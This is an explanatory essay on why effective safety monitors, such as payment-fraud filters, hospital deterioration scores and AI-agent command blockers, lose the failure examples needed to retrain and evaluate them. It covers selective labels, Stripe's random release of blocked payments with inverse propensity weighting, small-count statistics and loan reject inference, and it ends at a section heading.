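# How safety monitors that work lose the failure examples they need

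## How preventing failures removes the evidence about them

A safety monitor is a classifier, filter, risk score or human screener whose output leads to action against a predicted failure, meaning the bad outcome that the monitor exists to prevent. Card companies use monitors to stop fraudulent payments, hospitals to find patients who are about to deteriorate, online platforms to take down abusive posts, and developers of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to stop destructive commands. Engineers need examples of failures to train a monitor, and new ones later to retrain it and check that it still works. But a failure that the monitor prevents is never recorded as a failure, so a working monitor deprives engineers of the examples they need.

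Suppose a million events reach a filter and 10,000 of them are bad. The filter catches 90% of the bad events and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Good | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence, the share of all events that are failures, is 1%. Recall, the share of failures that the filter catches, is 90%, so the miss rate is 10%. Specificity, the share of harmless events that the filter leaves alone, is 99%. Precision, the share of blocked events that are failures, is only 48% (9,000 out of 18,900). It is this low because harmless events outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so blocking just 1% of them produces 9,900 wrongly blocked events.

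Now suppose that blocking an event also prevents anyone from finding out whether it was bad. The operator knows that the filter blocked 18,900 events but not how many of them were bad. The only visible failures are the 1,000 that the filter missed, among the 981,100 events that passed. The operator can no longer calculate any of the measures above. If all the blocked events were bad, recall was 95%; if all were harmless, recall was zero. Prevalence could be anything from 0.1% to 2%. The operator does know that about one passed event in a thousand was bad, but that could be because the filter caught most of the bad events or because there were few that month.

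Raise recall to 99%, and 100 visible failures remain.

### Hidden outcomes, changed outcomes and deterred attempts

Y(0) is the outcome of a case if the monitor leaves it alone, and Y(1) is the outcome if the monitor acts. A retrained monitor should predict Y(0), since it is meant to identify cases that would end badly without intervention. For a flagged case, Y(0) is a counterfactual outcome. The operator may lose it because it stays hidden, because the intervention replaces it with another outcome, or because the case never arises.

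Card fraud gives the plainest example of a hidden outcome. A payment turns out to be fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it and the bank takes the money back, a step that the trade calls a chargeback. A blocked payment can never lead to one. At the online marketplace eBay, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud model on payments from February 2026. About 2.06 million approved payments came with a fraud label, and 3.91 million blocked ones came without. (Those are the proportions of a training set, and eBay may well block a smaller share of its actual traffic.)

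Such data are said to have selective labels, because they contain the true outcome only for cases that an earlier decision let through. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

Data with selective labels can be used to test a stricter monitor, but not a more lenient one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to know whether a machine learning system could improve on its loan officers. When the system would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the repayment record showed which decision was right. When the system would have granted a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment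 record to check. In the worked example, a new filter that released 5,000 of the 18,900 blocked events might let through anywhere from 0 to 5,000 failures on top of the 1,000 that get through now. D'Amour, explaining a theorem by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that this uncertainty is proportional to the share of cases that the old system stopped and the new one would pass. Collecting more data under the old system does not reduce it.

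*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a learner that sees the true label only when it predicts one of two possible answers, much as one learns the taste of an apple only by biting into it. Suppose some rule available to the learner classifies every case correctly. A learner that sees every label then makes either a bounded number of mistakes over T cases or a number that grows in proportion to T. With one-sided feedback, there are also problems of intermediate difficulty, in which mistakes grow as √T, so a hundred times as many cases bring ten times as many mistakes. In those problems, the learner has to keep risking errors to learn. For the same reason, the payment company Stripe lets through a random share of the payments it would otherwise block.

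Hospitals have a different difficulty, because the intervention changes the outcome and leaves no visible gap in the record. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. The patient's file now combines all the signs of danger with a good outcome, so an analyst who compares predictions with outcomes counts a false alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on models that influence what they predict, calls this a self-negating feedback loop. The reverse also happens, when a loop adds failures to the record instead of removing them. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a score that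 rules out a form of life support for patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The patients die for lack of it, and their deaths seem to confirm the score.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, treat these effects of intervention as a separate source of bias from selective labels. The distinction is useful in practice because the second problem is much easier to notice. An engineer will see that 3.91 million payments have no label, but a treated patient has a plausible label that records the outcome with treatment, Y(1), when the engineer wanted the outcome without it, Y(0). Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work by Coston and colleagues showing that models fitted to such records underestimate risk for the high-risk people who respond best to the intervention, and who therefore benefit most from the monitor.

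Deterrence leaves no case to label. Between 1968 and 1972 the United States had 124 aircraft hijackings, counting failed attempts. From January 5, 1973, airlines had to search all passengers and their carry-on luggage for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten in the following three years. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist William Landes tried to estimate how much of the fall was due to deterrence, but the scarcity of hijackings made this harder. About half of the quarters in the study had no hijackings, so Landes could not calculate the chance of capture from those quarters' data and had to fill the gaps with estimates from a regression. If deterrence had worked perfectly, a dataset of hijackings would have contained no observation of its effect.

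There were other possible explanations too. The United States and Cuba agreed in February 1973 to extradite or punish hijackers. Hijackings outside the United States also fell, from 174 in 1968–72 to 56 in the years after, which fits the theory that hijacking was a worldwide fad. Landes checked whether American arrest rates and sentences also "predicted" foreign hijackings, as they should if their link with American ones was a coincidence. They did not, which supports deterrence. But although the drop in hijackings was obvious, the size of the deterrent effect remained uncertain. The working-paper version, *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (Landes 1977), estimated the added cost of screening at $194.24 million over four years, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking deterred. Dividing the total by the cost per hijacking gives between 21 and 60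 hijackings deterred, a roughly threefold range.

Forty years later, the US government had made little further progress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2017) that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had no data on the deterrent effect of any of its passenger security measures. These included armed air marshals, who cost about $800 million a year and whose value, officials said, was largely in deterrence. The TSA then studied how attackers change their plans in response to the security they perceive, from 2018 to 2021. This method is indirect, but releasing a sample of blocked cases would not have helped, because deterred attackers never make an attempt that could be blocked.

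### Labels that need an outcome and labels that need a look

Fraud, loan default and deterioration are outcome labels, which can be observed only if someone lets the case run its course. Other failures can be identified by inspection. A moderator can read a deleted post and judge whether it was abusive, and an airport officer can open a suitcase that the scanner has stopped. Guerdan and colleagues draw the same distinction in causal terms, separating prediction targets that the decision influences from those it does not. They treat toxicity ratings by human annotators as independent of the decision.

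Inspection labels ease the shortage considerably. If reviewers could inspect blocked events in the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 476 bad ones, and the operator would know the filter's precision to within three percentage points. The operator could also use the 9,000 caught failures for training. Missed failures would remain scarce. Some are discovered without a search, as when a cardholder reports fraud, but an abusive post may go unreported. At the example's rates, reviewers reading a random sample of the posts the filter allowed would find one missed failure in every 981 on average, so collecting 100 would mean reading about 98,000 posts.

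Labels from inspection are only as reliable as the reviewer's judgement. Guerdan and colleagues point out that ratings depend on who the annotator is, what context they see and how the instructions are worded. A reviewer looking at an AI agent's blocked command can tell that it would have deleted a folder, but perhaps not whether the folder mattered or whether the user wanted it gone.

Cases that could be inspected are not always inspected. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the fields with selective labels, along with lending, hiring and child welfare. This description fits wherever moderators read only what a filter or a user has flagged. Insurance has the same problem, because an insurer establishes fraud by investigating a claim, and claims that pass without investigation get no label. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*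 (2025) describes the usual practice, in which insurers always investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never those with the lowest. A type of fraud that the model scores low can then go unnoticed indefinitely.

### What happens to the next model and the next evaluation

If an engineer retrains the example filter only on events the old filter passed, the training data contains 1,000 failures instead of 10,000. Those 1,000 are useful because they show what the old filter missed. But the data lacks the 9,000 ordinary failures it blocked, so the new model has little basis for flagging others like them. It may even learn to treat a sign of failure as a sign of safety. Suppose the old filter blocked nearly every payment with some suspicious feature. The few it passed had other features that made them look legitimate, so in the training data the suspicious feature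 is associated with safe payments. Naive updating, which means retraining on data that the previous monitor has altered without correcting for it, can in this way undo what the previous monitor had learned.

When treatment prevents deterioration, a model retrained on the resulting records can underestimate the risk to untreated patients. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deterioration, and doctors treat them all, which halves the risk. Twenty deteriorate instead of 40. A model retrained on these records gives similar patients a 20% risk. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, the next 100 such patients go untreated and 40 deteriorate. Fybish and Susnjak list this underestimation among the main dangers of retraining after successful prevention.

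Blocking fraud also makes it harder to evaluate a replacement model. Qu and colleagues tested their new eBay model on payments from April to July 2026. With the threshold set to catch 80% of fraud by value, its precision was 55%, compared with 47% for the score already in production. Since only approved payments have fraud labels, the 80% covers only fraud that the old system had let through. Nobody knows how much of the blocked fraud the new model would have caught, and a replacement that missed much of it could still do well on this test.

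Models trained on selective labels can also score above chance on tested patients but below chance on untested ones. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three electrocardiogram (ECG) models on patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, to predict who would go on to have an artery reopened or bypassed. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. Among patients who had the examination, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Among patients whom nobody had tested, the same models scored between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting major heart events within 30 days.

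The proposed explanation is that doctors decide whom to examine using information the model lacks. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and that 100 of them have a heart disease that doesn't show on it. Because of chest pain or blood tests, doctors examine 80 of these 100, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Disease is then present in 47% of the examined patients and 2.4% of the rest, although all 1,000 have the same ECG. Doctors examine patients with an alarming ECG almost regardless of their other symptoms, so selection raises the rate of invisible disease much less among those examined. A model fitted to examined patients can therefore learn that a normal ECG is a bad sign.

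Heart events within 30 days are only a stand-in for missed disease, and they differ from the outcome the models had learned to predict. Schubert and colleagues have good evidence that this difference does not explain the misleading pattern. Models trained on forms of the disease that appear on an ECG kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, fell to 0.310. The pattern also appeared in a simulation that used exact risks for the tested group instead of a fitted model, so a larger sample of tested patients would not have removed it. Medical statisticians have known a version of this problem as verification bias since at least the 1980s.

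When an intervention changes the outcome, a successful monitor looks like one that overpredicts. Balcarcel and colleagues note that models paired with the most effective treatments may show the lowest accuracy once in use. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation of intensive care in which other researchers explored this effect. Clinicians may then lose faith in a model because its success has lowered its measured accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often staff follow the model's recommendations, because a fall in accuracy while staff follow them closely could be a sign of success. The fall could also be ordinary decay, and adherence figures alone cannot distinguish the two.

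People make the same mistake about precautions, which is known as the preparedness paradox. When a precaution keeps the damage small, they conclude that the danger was small and the precaution unnecessary. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of pandemic forecasts, which lose the public's trust when measures to limit the spread succeed and the predicted toll doesn't occur.

### The arithmetic of small counts

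Even the failures that stay visible support only rough conclusions when there are few of them. If failures occur independently, a count that averages n varies by about √n from one period to the next, which is a relative error of roughly 1/√n. The error is 3% for the example filter's 1,000 misses, 10% for the 100 misses of the filter with 99% recall, and 32% for the ten misses that a filter with 99.9% recall would leave. For the 52 recorded agent failures in the later case of Claude Code's auto mode, it is 14%. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice this error in each direction.

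These errors matter most when an operator wants to know whether a new version is better. Suppose the new version lets through a fifth fewer failures. If misses fall from 1,000 to 800, the difference is 200 with a standard error of √1,800, or about 42, which is too large a drop to plausibly attribute to chance. If a better filter's misses fall from 100 to 80, the difference is 20 with a standard error of about 13, which could easily be chance. The operator of that filter needs ten times as much traffic to show the same proportional improvement as clearly.

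At a count of zero the 1/√n rule breaks down, and another takes its place. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which that chance equals 5%:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, and so p ≈ 3/n.

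A thousand trials without a failure thus put the failure rate below 0.3%. In the worked example, reviewers who inspected 1,000 passed events and found no bad ones could rule out only a recall below about 70%, and they would first need to know that 1% of all events were bad. Showing that failures occur less than once in 100,000 trials takes 300,000 trials without a failure.

Both rules assume that trials are independent and alike. But fraudsters who find a gap in a filter tend to use it repeatedly, so the filter's failures arrive in clusters, and the real uncertainty is larger than either rule gives.

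## Card fraud at Stripe and the random release of blocked payments

Stripe processes online payments for other businesses. Its fraud product, Radar, gives each payment a risk score and blocks those that score too high. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat, who managed a product group at Stripe, explained how blocking fraud spoils the data for the next fraud model and what Stripe's engineers did about it.

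### Why the second model was worse

Manapat's account starts on December 31, 2013, when engineers train a classifier to predict whether a cardholder will dispute a payment as fraudulent. They train it on payments from January to September and validate it on those from October. They leave out November and December to allow 60 days for disputes to come in, because a cardholder may take weeks or months to notice a fraudulent charge, and until then the payment looks legitimate. The validation results are good, so the engineers put the model into use and block every payment that scores above 50 out of 100.

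In January a merchant complains that Stripe is turning away known good customers. The engineers can't tell whether they should raise the threshold to 70, because they have seen no outcome for any payment scoring above 50 since the launch.

A year later they train a new model on payments from 2014, with the same features and algorithm. It does much worse in validation and also does badly in use. The cause is naive updating. The first model spent the year blocking fraud, which left the second with few examples of it to learn from. Manapat agrees that fraudsters change their methods, but not enough to explain so sharp a drop. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk from Stripe, Leela Senthil Nathan warned that models trained this way "forget" how to detect the fraud missing from their training data.

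### Releasing one blocked payment in twenty

Manapat's first remedy is to let a random 5% of the flagged payments through and wait to see which ones cardholders dispute. In an example with invented numbers, 900,000 of a million payments score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. The system releases 5,000 of them at random, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent.

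The model's precision is therefore about 80%. Each released payment stands for 20 flagged ones, so the engineers estimate that the flagged payments included 20 × 4,000 = 80,000 frauds. They can then calculate recall:

80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) ≈ 0.89

This is the recall of a policy that blocks everything above 50. With the release in place, the system stops only about 76,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 84%.

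Engineers can also train the next model on the released payments, as long as they give each one the weight of 20 ordinary payments. Without the weights, only 4,000 of the 14,000 frauds in the training data (29%) would be of the kind that the old model catches, compared with 89% of all frauds. The same weights apply when they validate the new model.

Leaving out the weights does the most damage when the new model lacks some of the information that the old one used. Suppose that 200 payments look identical to the new model. The old model flagged 100 of them, of which 80 were fraudulent, and passed the other 100, of which one was fraudulent. The true fraud rate is 81 out of 200, or about 40%. After a 5% release, the training data contains five of the flagged payments, four of them fraudulent, along with the 100 that passed. A model trained without weights learns a fraud rate of 5 out of 105,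 or just under 5%. Giving each of the five released payments a weight of 20 brings the rate back to 81 out of 200.

Releasing nothing and labeling every blocked payment as fraud would be simpler, but later models would learn from labels that are partly wrong. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) examines this shortcut and treats the errors as a bias that builds up over time. In Manapat's example, the shortcut would label 20,000 good payments as fraud, or 18% of all the fraud labels, and the next model would learn to repeat the old one's false alarms.

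### Spending the releases where the model is unsure

Releasing the same share of payments at every score is wasteful. If the model is reasonably accurate, a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it costs money and gives engineers little new information. A payment with a score of 51 could easily be legitimate. Manapat therefore recommends a release probability that falls as the score rises, to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for the highest scores. Engineers can treat the losses as an exploration budget. If the risk team allows $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses a month, the engineers should spend most of it on payments near the threshold.

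The system then needs counterfactual logging to record what it did. For each payment, Stripe's engineers logged an identifier, the score, the probability of letting the payment through, the action the model would normally take and the action the system took. They added the outcome later for payments that went through. The table is based on Manapat's example and labels each payment with a letter.

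| Payment | Score | Probability of passing | Normal action | Action taken | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | Allow | Allow | Good | 1 |
| B | 45 | 1 | Allow | Allow | Fraud | 1 |
| C | 55 | 0.30 | Block | Block | Unknown | None |
| D | 65 | 0.20 | Block | Allow | Fraud | 5 |
| E | Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Block | Allow | Good | 4 |

Payment C stayed blocked, so it is left out of the calculation. Each of the others gets a weight of one divided by its probability of passing. Statisticians call this probability the propensity, and the method inverse propensity weighting. Manapat compares it to hearing that a fair coin came up heads ten times and guessing that it was flipped 20 times. In the same way, a released fraud that had a 1% chance of release represents about 100 frauds. Stripe adapted the method from research at Microsoft and Facebook on advertising, where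 people can click only the ads they are shown.

At the threshold of 50, the model flags D and E, whose weights add up to 9. Of these, only D is fraudulent, with a weight of 5, so precision is 5/9, or 0.56. The two frauds, B and D, have a total weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83.

The engineers can use the same rows to evaluate untried thresholds. At a threshold of 40, the model would also flag B, and precision would be 6/10 and recall 1. At 62, it would flag only D, and precision would be 1 and recall still 5/6. Five payments are too few to prove anything about a real system, but the engineers needed this calculation in January when the merchant complained.

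They can also test any number of new models on the same log, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions that are running. But if they try hundreds of models and pick the best, its result may be due to luck on that sample. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes an experimental fraud system that guards against this, tested on payments data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The system adopts a new blocking rule only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the rule's precision exceeds the existing precision by 15%.

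### How accurate the estimate is

Let pᵢ be the probability of releasing blocked fraud i, and let Rᵢ equal 1 if the system releases it and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of Rᵢ/pᵢ estimates the number of blocked frauds. Since Rᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ, each fraud adds 1 to the sum on average, so the estimate is right on average. The accuracy of a single weighted count like this depends mostly on how many failures the operator releases.

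In any one month it will be too high or too low. The variance of Rᵢ is pᵢ(1−pᵢ). Dividing Rᵢ by pᵢ divides its variance by pᵢ², which leaves (1−pᵢ)/pᵢ. If the system makes each release decision independently, the variances add up:

Variance of the estimated total = Σ (1−pᵢ)/pᵢ, summed over all the blocked frauds

At a release rate of 5%, each blocked fraud adds 0.95/0.05 = 19 to the variance of the estimated number of blocked frauds. With 80,000 blocked frauds, the variance is 1,520,000 and the standard error is its square root, about 1,230, or 1.5% of the blocked frauds. The engineers can count the 10,000 missed frauds directly, so the estimated recall is 80,000/90,000, or about 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.0015.

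If fraud is a thousand times rarer, with 80 frauds blocked and ten missed, the variance is 1,520 and the standard error is 39, or 49% of the blocked total. On average the system releases four of the 80, but it could easily release anywhere from one to eight, which would put estimated recall between 0.67 and 0.94. There is a 1.7% chance that it releases none, in which case estimated recall is zero.

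The relative error is about 1/√n, as it is for any small count, where n is the number of frauds released. To reduce it to 10% with only 80 blocked frauds, the engineers would have to release 56% of them, in effect switching the monitor off more than half the time. They could instead keep the 5% rate and wait until they had blocked 1,900 frauds. At 80 a month that would take two years, and the early cases would by then be of little use for understanding current fraud.

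Random release therefore suits failures that are common and do little harm individually. A large payment company can learn a good deal by letting through a few hundred frauds. An operator whose monitor prevents a handful of disasters a year would have to allow several of them to get even a rough estimate of the monitor's recall.

The engineers can get a more precise estimate by using the number of flagged payments, which they know exactly. Instead of multiplying 4,000 frauds by 20, they multiply the 100,000 flagged payments by the 80% fraud rate among those released. Both methods give 80,000, but the second estimate doesn't depend on how many payments the system happened to release, and its standard error is about 550 rather than about 1,230. This works because most of the flagged payments are fraudulent. When most flags are false alarms, as is common with rare failures, the improvement nearly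 disappears.

A steeply falling release curve creates a different problem by making the estimates unstable. Manapat described a chart of Stripe's estimated precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, in which the numbers jumped dramatically because a few payments had enormous weights. If the system releases one in 10,000 payments at a score of 100, a single released payment counts as 10,000, and the estimate jumps when that payment enters the window and again when it leaves. Suppose 1,000 frauds in a window have that score. About 90% of the time, the system will release none of them, and they will add nothing to the estimate. Most of the rest of the time, it will release one, and they will add 10,000, ten times the true number.

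The usual confidence intervals are unreliable here. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), a study of banner advertising data, warns that the normal approximation behind them probably fails when weights are very large relative to the sample. Manapat suggests bootstrapping, which means drawing rows from the log at random, with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times and recalculating precision and recall each time to see how much they vary. This works well with millions of rows, but if the log contains no fraud with a score of 100, the new samples won't contain any either.

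Another remedy is to cap the largest weights. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for checking the quality of online content, does this when estimating the share of bad items that the system misses. Capping makes the estimate steadier but biases it downward, since a fraud that should count as 10,000 might count as only 100. Avoiding such low release probabilities is usually better.

### Who pays for the released fraud

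Suppose each fraudulent payment costs $100 and Manapat's million payments are a month's traffic. The 4,000 frauds released at the 5% rate would cost $400,000, forty times the $10,000 budget. The budget would cover 100 frauds, or one in 800 of those blocked. The standard error would then be about 8,000, or 10%, on the number of blocked frauds and about one percentage point on recall. For a failure this common, a modest budget is enough to measure recall, though 100 examples may be too few to train on.

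Some, perhaps many, of the released payments are legitimate, and the merchant gains those sales. According to Stripe's *How we built it* (2023), about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If that fraud rate covers payments before any blocking, about half of the payments Radar blocked would be legitimate even if it caught every fraud.

When a released payment proves fraudulent, the merchant bears the loss unless Stripe covers it, because a chargeback takes the money from the business that sold the goods. In *Transaction risk prevention*, part of its current documentation, Stripe holds merchants responsible for the payments they accept, including those that later prove fraudulent. A merchant could therefore pay for an experiment that improves the model for everyone.

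The cost also varies between merchants. In *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe* (2025), Emily Sands, who leads Stripe's data and machine learning group, told Patrick McKenzie that fraud is very expensive for sellers of physical goods, who lose the product and the shipping. A software company loses much less because serving one more customer costs it little. A processor could release a larger share of blocked payments at software companies and still get correct estimates if it logged each payment's probability of release. But its estimates for sellers of physical goods would be less precise.

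Sometimes the damage falls on a business that had no part in the original payment. In card testing, criminals make tiny purchases to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Sands explained that they then use the working cards for larger purchases or sell them. Releasing a one-dollar test may cost the merchant very little, but it can show a criminal that the card is worth using elsewhere.

### What release cannot show

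Fraudsters can exploit random release by trying again. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of release, someone who attempts the same payment ten times has a 40% chance of getting through at least once. The error calculations also assume that payments are independent, and repeated attempts break that assumption. Manapat's solution is to decide once per checkout session and release or block every attempt in it. This helps only when the system recognizes that the attempts belong together. McKenzie describes professional fraudsters who study one day's results and try something different the next.

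Inverse propensity weighting gives no information about payments that the system never releases, because their release probability p is zero and the weight 1/p is undefined. If engineers decide that payments with a score of 100 are too dangerous to release, the estimated number of blocked frauds will leave out every fraud with that score, and the engineers can't tell from the released data how many there were. They can still report precision and recall for the scores they do release. They can also assume that every payment with a score of 100 is fraudulent, but they can't test that assumption.

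Other companies can also stop a card payment. If the bank that issued the card refuses a payment that Stripe released, there is no outcome to observe. The released sample therefore shows what would happen if Stripe stopped blocking while the banks carried on, but not what would happen if Stripe announced that it had stopped, since fraudsters who now avoid Stripe's merchants would presumably come back.

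Finally, the evidence arrives late. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a paper on predicting payment risk, notes that chargebacks can still take months, so releasing blocked payments cannot help much against a sudden attack. Tan and colleagues imitated this delay by replaying nine weeks of payments and withholding each week's outcomes for two weeks. In the eighth week, a single coordinated attack produced 206 of the 235 frauds, and the outcomes would have arrived only after the replay was over. A conventional model missed much of the attack, even with regular retraining. A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent history caught 38 percentage points more of the attack than the conventional model, without having seen any examples of it.

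### What payment companies reported in 2025 and 2026

Payment companies still use random release, though they say little about it. Adyen, another large payment processor, describes the practice most openly. According to its current documentation, Adyen settles a very small random share of all transactions, called "control traffic", regardless of their risk assessment. If a cardholder disputes a control payment that Adyen would otherwise have blocked, the company knows the block would have been right. Because Adyen draws the sample from all payments and not just flagged ones, this is a randomized holdout, a design that also appears in pre-eclampsia screening.

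Stripe's current documentation is less clear. The company writes that it changes the reported risk score for a small subset of payments to measure its models, including their false positive rate and recall, and to collect data for new ones. By default, Radar blocks payments that score 75 or more, so lowering a score below 75 would normally let the payment through. The practice is very probably a form of the method Manapat described, but Stripe does not disclose how it selects the payments, how many there are or whether it releases ones it would have blocked.

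Stripe's other recent publications do not mention releasing blocked payments, although some of their figures seem to require something like it. *Optimizing payments at scale* reports that Radar blocks fewer than 0.05% of legitimate transactions. Samuel Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (2026) reports that fraud models customized for individual businesses detect at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false positives. Counting false positives requires knowing or estimating what would have happened to the blocked payments if they had gone through.

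Besides blocking or allowing a payment, Stripe can now show the customer a puzzle to filter out bots or ask the bank to verify the cardholder. It predicts how each intervention would affect fraud, completed sales and costs, and chooses the one with the highest expected profit. Stripe sees more outcomes this way than when it blocks payments, but the interventions change more of them. If a customer passes the bank's check and never disputes the payment, Stripe learns that the payment was safe with the check, but not whether it would have been safe without it. To find out, Stripe would have to skip the check at random for some payments and log the probability of skipping it, just as it would when skipping a block.

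Stripe can identify some types of fraud without releasing any blocked payments. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* reports that a new model raised Stripe's detection rate for card testing from 59% to 97%. Card testing is a run of tiny payments on one stolen card after another, and the pattern is recognizable from the attempts themselves, even if every one fails.

The travel site Booking.com has looked for a way to release fewer blocked payments. *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection* (2024) describes fraud models that the company's researchers trained and tested on a control group. A larger group supplies more examples of fraud but costs more. The researchers trained models on random samples of 5% to 100% of the group, ten times at each size. They concluded that pre-training a model without fraud labels could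 allow a smaller control group, or higher recall at the same precision. But pre-training only reduces the number of labelled frauds needed for training, and the company still has to let through as many frauds as before to measure recall within a given margin.

A US patent application, *Automatic Control Group Generation* (2026), proposes using machine learning to help choose control transactions. The system learns how the control group differs from other transactions and updates the group accordingly.

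Other researchers avoid releasing blocked payments. Tan and colleagues rate payments from 1 to 5 and block those rated 4 or 5. To judge whether it is safe to unblock some of the payments rated 4, they look at similar payments rated 3, which went through. Qu and colleagues estimate the risk of eBay's blocked payments from the scores of newer models, an approach related to those lenders use for refused loans. They gave a language model 14 pieces of information about each blocked payment and had it write the formula that rewards the fraud model for blocking or passing. The formula used only two of them, the newest risk score and the type of customer. Estimating risk this way does not require releasing any fraud, but it depends on the newest score being informative about payments that eBay blocked. Qu and colleagues warn that if the old system blocked a payment because of information the new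 models lack, the new policy may inherit the old system's bias.

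## Loan refusals and the attempt to infer outcomes nobody saw

Loan records have selective labels because a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepted. A lender could randomly approve some applicants it would normally refuse, as Stripe does with blocked payments, but it would expect to lose money on those loans. Lenders have therefore tried for decades to infer from existing records how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice known as reject inference. Its value is still disputed. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that some in the field attribute any benefit to pure chance, while others report moderate improvements.

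### Three ways to fill the gap

A lender's monitor is a scorecard, a model that uses recorded features to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. Suppose 2,000 people apply for loans and the lender records only whether each has a good or poor credit history.

| Credit history | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults among accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,000 | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 |
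| Poor | 1,000 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 |

Of the 1,000 accepted applicants, 80 defaulted, or 8%. The lender wants to know the rate for all 2,000.

In one method, lenders usually build a scorecard on the accepted applicants, use it to guess the outcomes of the refused ones, and then build a new scorecard on both groups combined, according to the documentation of the software company MathWorks. The simplest version labels everyone above some predicted risk as a defaulter. A 10% cutoff labels all 800 refused applicants with poor histories as defaulters, which makes the estimated default rate for the whole pool 44%. A 25% cutoff labels none of them as defaulters, and the estimate is 4%. A more careful lender would label 5% of the refused applicants with good histories and 20% of those with poor ones as defaulters, which gives an estimate of 12.5%.

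Reweighting leaves out the refused applicants and counts each accepted one as more than one person, as in Stripe's inverse propensity weighting. Stripe sets its release probabilities, but the lender has to estimate its acceptance probabilities. Here an accepted applicant with a good history counts as 1.25 people and one with a poor history as 5. The estimate is then 50 + 200 = 250 defaults among 2,000 applicants, or 12.5% again.

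The two estimates agree because both assume that refused applicants would default as often as accepted ones with the same recorded features. When this is true, statisticians call the outcomes "missing at random". Suppose instead that loan officers also interviewed the applicants and turned away those who seemed evasive, and that the refused applicants would have defaulted twice as often as accepted ones with the same history. The true rate would then be 21%. The lender's records would be the same in either case, so no analysis of them can show whether the assumption holds. A method called parcelling lets the lender raise the estimated default rates of refused applicants by a chosen amount. Doubling them would give the correct answer here, but the lender would need to know already that refused applicants default twice as often.

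The third approach is to model the selection itself, rather than assume that accepted and refused applicants are alike. The economist James Heckman's 1979 model has one equation for acceptance and another for the outcome, and allows the unrecorded influences on the two to be correlated. A lender could use that correlation to calculate how much riskier the refused applicants are. But to estimate it, the lender has to either assume a shape for the distribution of the unrecorded influences, usually a normal curve, or find something that affects acceptance but not repayment.

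A related method needs a "shadow variable", a feature that predicts default but has no direct effect on acceptance. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, shows why lenders rarely have one. A scorecard built to predict default uses every feature that helps, so all of those features affect acceptance. The exceptions are features whose relationship to default the scorecard cannot represent, such as a curved relationship in a linear model.

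Bücker reexamined a German bank's 9,780 loan applications, which he and others had analyzed in 2013 using the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable. That number had almost no effect on acceptance, but it barely predicted default. The earlier estimate was that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for applicants who would repay, but Bücker's recalculated 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000 times. Reweighting also worked poorly on the same data. The bank accepted only 6.5% of new customers, so one accepted applicant had to represent 307 people, and the weighted sample was only as informative as 342 applications.

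### The loans Monedo approved at random

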